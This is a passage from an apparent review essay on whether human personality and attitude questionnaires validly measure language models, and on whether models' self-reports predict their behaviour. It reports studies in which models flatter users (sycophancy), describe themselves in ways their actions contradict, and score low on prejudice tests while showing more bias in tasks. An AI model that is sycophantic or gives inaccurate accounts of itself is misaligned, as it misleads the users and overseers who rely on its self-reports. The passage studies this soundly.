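People's answers don't reach 0.95 either, and with one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as well as theirs. (The human figure for all five traits also comes from the 50-item questionnaire, so that column is only a rough comparison.) The difference is clearer when the structure is more realistic. Dividing each trait into three subscales improves the fit for people but makes it much worse for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree makes the fit for people acceptable or very near it, but the software could not find a solution with that factor for the language models.

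The human structure fitted none of the models, so Sühr and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire was not measurement invariant. They could not go on to test whether the loadings and intercepts were equal, because that test requires a structure that fits both groups.

Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit for the five traits. This is possible because alpha depends only on how strongly the items in a scale correlate and how many there are. If the items have equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, the formula for $k$ items becomes

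$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{r}}$$

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.36 have an alpha of 0.87, whether the correlation comes from neuroticism or from a habit of giving flattering answers. Meyer and colleagues saw the effect of such habits across 29 scales and tasks. The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on those with few or no reversed items, but the items on balanced ones hardly correlated.

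### Comparing 244 models

A researcher with enough models can treat each one as a single test taker instead of using fictional people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, did this with 244 models from 49 families.

They first checked whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires suit what they are supposed to measure (content validity). The original items did not reach an adequate standard for language models, but items adapted for models could. Some originals, such as "I like to go to parties", would fail because they assume the respondent can do things a language model can't.

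The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. After models were trained to follow instructions, their scores shifted toward socially desirable traits.

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. In an earlier critique, *LLMs Aren’t Human*, the same team listed six defining characteristics of personality and found that language models did not fully meet any of them.

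A less damaging explanation for the merging of the traits is that training may actually make models friendlier, more orderly and more curious at the same time, and some models more so than others. An accurate test would then show these traits rising and falling together. Even so, a researcher would learn little more from the four separate scores than from any one of them.

Models can still differ reliably from one another despite the 3 percent figure. On the distress and warmth scales of Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, models kept nearly the same rank order over eight months. The Big Five may not capture such differences well.

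### The case for valid scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defense of personality tests for language models. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It reports that scores from some models are reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations", with stronger evidence for larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

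The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, along with scales for related things such as aggression, mood, values and creativity. They presented each item separately and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They combined 50 short descriptions of people, 5 introductory phrases and 5 wordings of the answer options to make 1,250 versions of the prompt, and treated each version as a respondent who had completed every questionnaire.

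They then checked the scores much as psychologists check a new test:

- For reliability, the items in a scale should agree. In GPT-4o, alpha was at least 0.95 for every trait on the long questionnaire. In PaLM 62B, a model without the extra training, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.
- For convergent validity, the two questionnaires should agree about the same trait. Their average correlation was 0.90 in GPT-4o and in Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model, and close to zero in the models without the extra training.
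- For discriminant validity, that correlation should be well above the correlations between different traits. The researchers required an average difference of at least 0.40. GPT-4o reached 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.28.
- For criterion validity, scores should relate to other scales as they do in people. In the larger trained models, for example, respondents with high agreeableness scores had low aggression scores.

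A model that answered at random could not produce these results, and one that always agreed would struggle to. The results show that large models connect hundreds of statements about personality in a fairly human way. St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* quotes Serapio-García as saying that the method makes it possible to validate an AI evaluation, and that rules are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring.

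The discriminant validity figures also give some support to the critics. Subtracting the average difference from the average correlation for the same trait gives the typical size of the correlation between different traits, which is $0.90 - 0.48 = 0.42$ for GPT-4o and $0.84 - 0.28 = 0.56$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers note that the Big Five are only weakly related in people. So the traits were already more strongly correlated in these data than in people, though much less than in the comparison of 244 models.

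### Where the variation came from

The 1,250 respondents were one model given 1,250 prompts, which differed mostly in their description of a person. One describes someone who never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Others more or less state the trait, such as "I'm usually very shy" or "People notice how organized I am". A model that disagrees with "I am the life of the party" after a prompt containing "shy" is interpreting the description correctly. It will probably do the same on the second questionnaire, which follows the same description, and this alone produces a high correlation between the two.

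A novelist who filled in both questionnaires for each of 50 characters would probably do well on all four checks. The results would show that the novelist understands people and remembers the characters, but they wouldn't measure the novelist's own extraversion.

The 1,250 respondents were also based on only 50 character descriptions, each used 25 times. If most of the variation comes from the descriptions, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 1,250. Some descriptions are nearly the same. A widow who wants to be a famous photographer appears twice, with the sentences in a different order.

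Serapio-García and colleagues chose this design because a correlation can't be calculated without variation, and because they wanted differences that they could reproduce and carry over from one questionnaire to the next. They call the traits "synthetic" throughout. Their result supports the claim that a model can portray people consistently, but it does not show that GPT-4o has a measurable personality of its own.

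The researchers considered factor analysis inappropriate, partly because repeating the descriptions with different instructions did not create enough random variation between individuals. They ran an exploratory version anyway. Over 72 percent of the items loaded sufficiently on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45 percent in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

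The table compares the sources of variation in the main studies.

| Study | Test takers | What differs between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 prompts per model | Mainly the description of a person | High reliability, and agreement between two questionnaires |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 prompts per model and version | The description, or a planted first answer | High reliability in two of three models, but no human factor structure |
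| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | The model | Mostly response bias |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | The model | Four traits merge into one |

The first study's results differ from those of the last two largely because the variation came from different sources. Descriptions of people differ in the ways that people do, so a model that understands the descriptions should reproduce some of the human pattern, but 244 models need not differ from one another in those ways.

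It doesn't explain why the first two studies disagree. Sühr and colleagues took their descriptions from an early version of the other study, and they too found high alphas for GPT-4 and Llama 2. They suggest that PaLM may be better at simulating people, or that the longer questionnaire may work better. Length alone makes a large difference to alpha. With 60 items per trait, as in the long questionnaire, an average correlation of only 0.10 between items gives an alpha of 0.87, the same as 12 items with an average correlation of 0.36. The two teams also checked different things. One checked whether scale scores related to other scale scores as expected. The other checked whether the items had the same underlying structure as in people, and a model can fail this check even if it passes the first.

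The objection about fictional people also applies to the critics' evidence. GPT-4 failed to reproduce the five factors while playing 100 characters, which showed that its portrayals of people were less structured than real people. That is hardly evidence about GPT-4's own traits, if it has any.

Results depend heavily on what the researcher varies. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (November 2026) conditioned two language models, Qwen and Llama, on trait values instead of written descriptions, then tested them on the BFI-2, whose items they had not seen in training. The loadings resembled those from people who had taken the questionnaire in Czech, with an average congruence of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. A congruence of 1 would mean that the two sets of loadings were proportional, and psychologists commonly want at least 0.85 before they call two factors similar. So the models came fairly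 close to the human structure once the researchers had supplied the five traits. By contrast, *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports an experiment that used a 30-item short form of the BFI-2 with conversational agents, and the first of its five factors mixed items from four traits.

### Does the problem extend to performance tests?

Other self-report questionnaires have similar problems. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, studied tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that researchers can't use them on language models without adapting them.

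Performance test scores are easier to interpret because each answer is right or wrong regardless of the test's factor loadings. A claim about how many questions a chatbot answers correctly doesn't require measurement invariance.

The same argument applies when a researcher uses correct answers as evidence of a general ability. Intelligence tests often include vocabulary because people who know many words also tend to reason well. A chatbot has processed far more text than anyone could read, so it may know the words without reasoning as well as that vocabulary would indicate in a person. In terms of the model, the vocabulary items have a higher intercept for chatbots, meaning that a chatbot gets more of them right than a person with the same level of reasoning. A total score that includes these items overstates the chatbot's reasoning, much as the low intercept in the earlier example made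 the score understate neuroticism.

Response bias can affect performance tests too. LLaMA2-70B reported a faux pas in every story, which is like answering 4 to every item on a questionnaire. The control stories served the same purpose as reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues found that gambling tasks also need to be balanced, because if the risky option is always labeled B, a model that tends to choose B looks like a risk taker. Having the model make a choice therefore doesn't guarantee that a task is safer than a questionnaire.

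Comparisons between chatbots and people may also not carry over from one task to another. The position paper cites experiments that rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. Programs mostly kept their rank order on the new images, but their accuracy changed a lot. Other researchers found that even the rank order was stable only among programs trained on the same data. People and chatbots have learned from very different material, so a chatbot that outscores people on one test of social reasoning may not do so on another.

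A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting a total score only as a summary of how a chatbot did on certain tasks, but can't do this with a personality score.

### What data would settle it

The position paper adopts a definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that the trait exist and that differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. More studies with fictional people won't test either condition for the chatbot itself.

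One useful study would give a balanced questionnaire, in several wordings, to many models given no description and to a large sample of people. Researchers would first check whether the same factors appear in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are equal. Defenders of human tests should expect the five traits to separate after correcting for the bias. If four of them merge again, defenders would have to limit their claim to portrayals of people. The main obstacle is the small number of independent models, since even the 244 models came from only 49 families.

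Such a study is at least feasible, because consistent factors can appear across models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the five factors of a questionnaire written for chatbots stayed almost the same when the analysis used only each model's average answers, which removes the variation between runs. None of the factors had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait. But stable factors are not enough, because the questionnaire's direct statements and its scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07).

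Researchers can also do something with language models that psychologists can't do with people, which is to change the supposed trait and see what happens to the answers. Suppose they train a model on ordinary conversations that make it more anxious, without using any questionnaire items. If this raises the trait by an amount $\delta$ and the human loadings apply, the answer to item $i$ should rise by

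$$\lambda_i \delta$$

Answers to an item with a loading of 0.6 should move twice as far as answers to one with a loading of 0.3. Agreement with reversed items should fall, and answers to items for other traits should barely move. A general shift toward agreement would fail this test, and so would a change in only the items that mention anxiety by name.

Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores follow the personality a model is told to have. Their prompts used 104 adjectives and nine levels of intensity, telling a model to be "extremely anxious", for example. In 11 of 12 models, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. However, the adjectives closely resemble the questionnaire items, so a model could succeed by matching words of similar meaning. Changing the model through unrelated conversations would be a stricter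 test.

Equal intercepts would be the hardest to establish. If developers train a chatbot to deny every kind of distress, its scores on all the neuroticism items may fall roughly in proportion to their loadings. A chatbot that really was less neurotic would produce the same scores. Researchers would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to tell these two cases apart, however many items it had.

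## Whether test scores predict what the chatbot does

A test score can be useful even if nobody is sure what it measures, as long as it predicts something. A score that neither matches a human trait nor predicts anything is much harder to defend. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that Big Five scores help predict mortality, divorce and career success in people, and an insurer could use such predictions without settling what neuroticism is. The same could be true of chatbots. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance between 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires, which makes it harder to read the scores as measures of separate human traits. But if that component predicted how often a chatbot flatters its users, a company would have good reason to measure it.

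The main case for giving chatbots personality tests mostly leaves open whether the scores predict what a chatbot does. Serapio-García and colleagues compared personality scores with 11 other measures, but those also came from questionnaires. They also had four models write text with a prescribed personality, and gave all four their top rating for expressing it. This is evidence that a prompt can change both a model's answers and its writing, but it doesn't show that a model's score without such a prompt predicts its behavior.

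### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues directly compared test scores with behavior in a study posted in October 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They gave 17 models three questionnaires, sending each item separately and repeating everything with five random seeds. They then gave the models a realistic task for each questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Example of an item | Task | Measure of behavior |
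|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, 22 items | "Women are too easily offended." | Write 24 reference letters for a woman and 24 for a man | Difference in gender-stereotyped vocabulary |
| Racism, 8 items | Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder | Recommend neighborhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | Difference in how prosperous the neighborhoods are |
| Morality, 30 items | "It can never be right to kill a human being." | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that favors a moral value, such as fairness |

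The researchers first checked reliability. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 Americans. Most also kept at least 75 percent of their answers when the researchers changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Reversing the order of the options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test after the reversal, although the 14-billion-parameter version kept 91 percent. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate.

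Related scores also correlated much as they do in people. Sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, and respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. These estimates are rough because a correlation of 0.47 among 17 models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8.

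But the scores did not predict behavior. Every correlation between a test and its task was either negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that looked less prejudiced on the test tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters had the most stereotyped vocabulary of the 16 models in this comparison. (One model followed the task instructions too poorly to include.)

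Model size may explain some of the negative correlation for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but favor white users more in their recommendations. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap on an index of neighborhood prosperity rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. A more capable model may be better both at recognizing a racist statement and at connecting a user's race with particular neighborhoods. The smallest model of all, Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of only 0.01, possibly because it couldn't tell the neighborhoods apart. Comparing models of similar size would help to test this explanation, but even if it is right, a company that chooses the model with the lowest racism score may still get one that favors white users more.

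A test can be moderately reliable but have poor validity, because the same habit can produce consistent answers on the test and have no effect on the task. A chatbot trained to reject prejudiced statements will reject "Women are too easily offended" in almost any wording. It will also reject racist statements, so its scores on the sexism and racism tests will correlate. A request for a reference letter contains no prejudiced statement to reject, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the safeguards may not activate there.

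### Personality scores and behavioral tasks

*The Personality Illusion* asked whether personality scores predict behavior in 12 models that had been trained to follow instructions. The models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior and pursue goals. They also did four tasks, which gave five measures:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earned points and others lost them.
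- In a word-association test, it paired names from different social groups with good and bad words.
- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. One measure was whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and the other was whether its two ratings agreed.
- In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion.

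Research on people suggests which way most of the relationships between traits and behavior on the tasks should go. More agreeable people should give in to others more often, for example, and people with better self-regulation should take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of these relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

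Larger models did somewhat better. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68 percent of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82 percent, but only Qwen3 235B's result was distinguishable from chance. With 12 models, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would do that well by luck.

The design made a null result likely within any single model. The questionnaires and tasks were in separate chats, and each model had 27 runs, which combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. Write $S$ for the self-report score, $B$ for the behavior and $c$ for the settings. Once the settings are fixed, answers in separate chats are independent, so

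$$\text{Cov}(S, B) = \text{Cov}\big(E[S \mid c],\, E[B \mid c]\big)$$

The score and the behavior can vary together only if the settings affect both. If one run happens to produce a more agreeable self-description, that chance difference can't affect a different chat. The analysis also adjusted for temperature and prompt, which would have removed some of the remaining connection. A result near chance within one model is therefore weak evidence about whether agreeable *models* are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones. The analyses that combined several models are more relevant, and they also found few consistent relationships.

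The persona experiments avoid this problem because the researchers changed the prompt deliberately. They used three prompting methods to tell the models to be agreeable or self-regulated, then tried to infer from the answers whether a persona had been used. With one method, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by about 52 ($e^{3.95}$), compared with only 1.03 for sycophancy. The effect on sycophancy was small with every method, though statistically significant in at least one case, and the self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking.

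Persona prompts may affect other kinds of behavior more. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports effects on both capabilities and safety. Serapio-García and colleagues may have got better results with a writing task because it is easier to write in an agreeable tone than to work out how an agreeable person would play a card game.

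### Questionnaires and everyday advice

Most people use chatbots for questions and advice, so card games may be a poor test of a chatbot's personality. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead used 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. If people who scored high on a value or trait tended to rate a reply as similar, the reply was labelled with that value or trait.

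Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each reply. They used these probabilities to rank ten values and five personality traits in each model, then compared the rankings with those from questionnaires. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
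| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Two questionnaires agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the probabilities the model gave to five replies. These probabilities are an imperfect measure of behavior, because a model might never write any of the five replies, and longer replies are less probable regardless of content. The difference in agreement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for length.

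People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so the questionnaires and the replies are at least somewhat related. However, that check compared people with one another, while the models' results concern the order of values within each model.

The wording of the questionnaires seems to be part of the problem. Models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item measured, but they could hardly ever do so for the replies. The researchers then made the items less obvious, for example by changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the intended trait accounted for 49 percent of the variance between a model's answers to different items before the rewording and 24 percent after it. The drop for values was smaller and less certain, from 53 to 43 percent. Some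 of the consistency in the original answers had apparently come from models recognizing what the items measured. On average, the reworded questionnaires also agreed better with the replies.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the test and the task more closely. They turned questionnaire items into statements about giving advice. For example, an item about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a statement that the model advises people to do this. They used 155 such statements to produce 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario. The researchers then asked 25 models to rate the statements and to advise users in the scenarios.

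All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to an even split between two actions. Someone writing the scenarios could push every model above 50 percent by making the impulsive option more sensible. Comparing the models with each other gives better evidence, and their self-ratings often failed to predict which ones gave more impulsive advice. The comparison included only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so an obviously right answer is unlikely to have overridden a model's usual tendency.

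### When self-reports do predict behavior

Some of the team behind *The Personality Illusion* later found that test scores did predict what the models did under some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the task itself. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the new items were more like "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models, giving the questionnaire and the task either in the same chat or in separate ones.

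When asked in the same chat as the tasks, the specific questions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average, excluding the word-association test of bias. That is close to the 0.47 that Kocielnik and colleagues cite for people's intentions and behavior. The best Big Five correlations on the same tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. The table shows the results for the specific questions when the researchers put the questions and tasks in separate chats. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one condition matched its behavior in the other.

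| Task | Self-report and behavior, same chat | Self-report and behavior, separate chats | Behavior in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Bias in word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire had evidently influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict. When the researchers gave the questionnaire and the behavior test in separate chats instead of the same one, the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior changed. Qwen 235B's behavior almost reversed (a correlation of −0.96). This model, the largest in its family, had stood out in *The Personality Illusion*, but its overall correlation between self-report and behavior fell from 0.72 in the same chat to −0.14 in separate chats. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and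 Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

The honesty result is more encouraging. Each model answered two versions of the questionnaire about different policies, so a correlation could persist after the reset if the model endorsed the policy it usually followed. For bias, the correlation persisted but was negative, so stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Including this task lowers the average correlation in the same chat from 0.40 to 0.25. A dependable negative correlation could still help forecast behavior, but anyone who took the model's stated intentions at face value would be misled.

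Personas again changed the self-reports more than the behavior. They made the self-reports more consistent between chats but didn't restore a positive correlation in any of the nine models that lacked one.

### Are these fair tests?

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that people's self-reports don't predict single acts very well either. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior at no more than about 0.20. Such a trait can still be useful, because many acts together are easier to predict than one. If a trait correlates at $r$ with each act, and the acts correlate at $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with the average of $k$ acts is

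$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

With $r = 0.20$ and $\rho = 0.10$, the correlation with the average of 20 acts is about 0.53. This is a good defense against a study that uses one card game, but a weaker one against Jung and colleagues, who averaged each model's recommendations over 200 housing prompts, or Taubenfeld and colleagues, who used more than 2,000 scenarios. It also doesn't explain why only about half of the significant relationships in *The Personality Illusion* went in the human direction, since weak relationships should still mostly go in that direction.

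Another reply is that the tasks may measure behavior poorly, and the reference letters give some grounds for this. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" in a letter about Kelly adds to the count while "his work" in a letter about Joseph does not. If the researchers used the list as printed, part of each model's sexism score reflects English grammar. This would raise every model's score, but it would change the models' ranking only if some used more pronouns than others.

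*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* addressed this reply by measuring how reliable its criterion was. For that study, 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the ratings, the estimated correlation without measurement error is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

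After correction, the correlation for verbosity, the tendency to add disclaimers and other unrequested material, rose from 0.40 to 0.71, though the uncorrected estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The other four correlations stayed between −0.18 and 0.26. The people's ratings were most reliable for how guarded a model was, where the corrected correlation was −0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the ratings can't easily explain that mismatch.

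The choice of criterion can also make a questionnaire look better than it is. Language models' ratings of how responsive the answers were correlated at 0.53 with the tested models' self-reports, while people's ratings correlated at only 0.18. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the finding needs replicating, but researchers who use only chatbots as judges may be comparing how different models represent a good assistant.

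The questionnaire and the behavior test may also use prompts that are too different for one to predict the other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* acknowledges a possible explanation, that a numbered rating scale might make a chatbot respond in a way that it doesn't in ordinary conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues' results support this explanation, since specific questions in the same chat predicted behavior much better. But Taubenfeld and colleagues matched the statements to the scenarios and found that they still predicted behavior poorly. A score that applies only while the questionnaire is in the context is also of little use to a company whose customers' chats won't include it.

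### Do performance tests do better?

Performance tests, such as false-belief stories, have a clear advantage over asking a chatbot whether it is considerate, because the chatbot has to solve a problem rather than describe itself. The studies above compare self-descriptions with behavior, so their low correlations aren't evidence against performance tests.

It remains uncertain whether success on one task carries over to another. In the sycophancy tests, the models' behavior on the same task changed when a questionnaire was removed from the context, so a behavioral test can be a poor guide even to the behavior it samples if the conditions change. Results from false-belief and faux pas stories are similar. Models that solved the standard story about a moved object failed when the object was in plain sight, and GPT-4 could identify the more likely explanation of a tactless remark but seldom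 offered it unprompted.

Someone choosing a chatbot tutor would want to know whether it notices when a student has misunderstood the question. A useful study would give many models false-belief stories with controls, then have each model tutor students who hold a mistaken belief but don't mention it. If the models that did best on the stories also noticed more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for general ability, the test would predict something that matters to the student.
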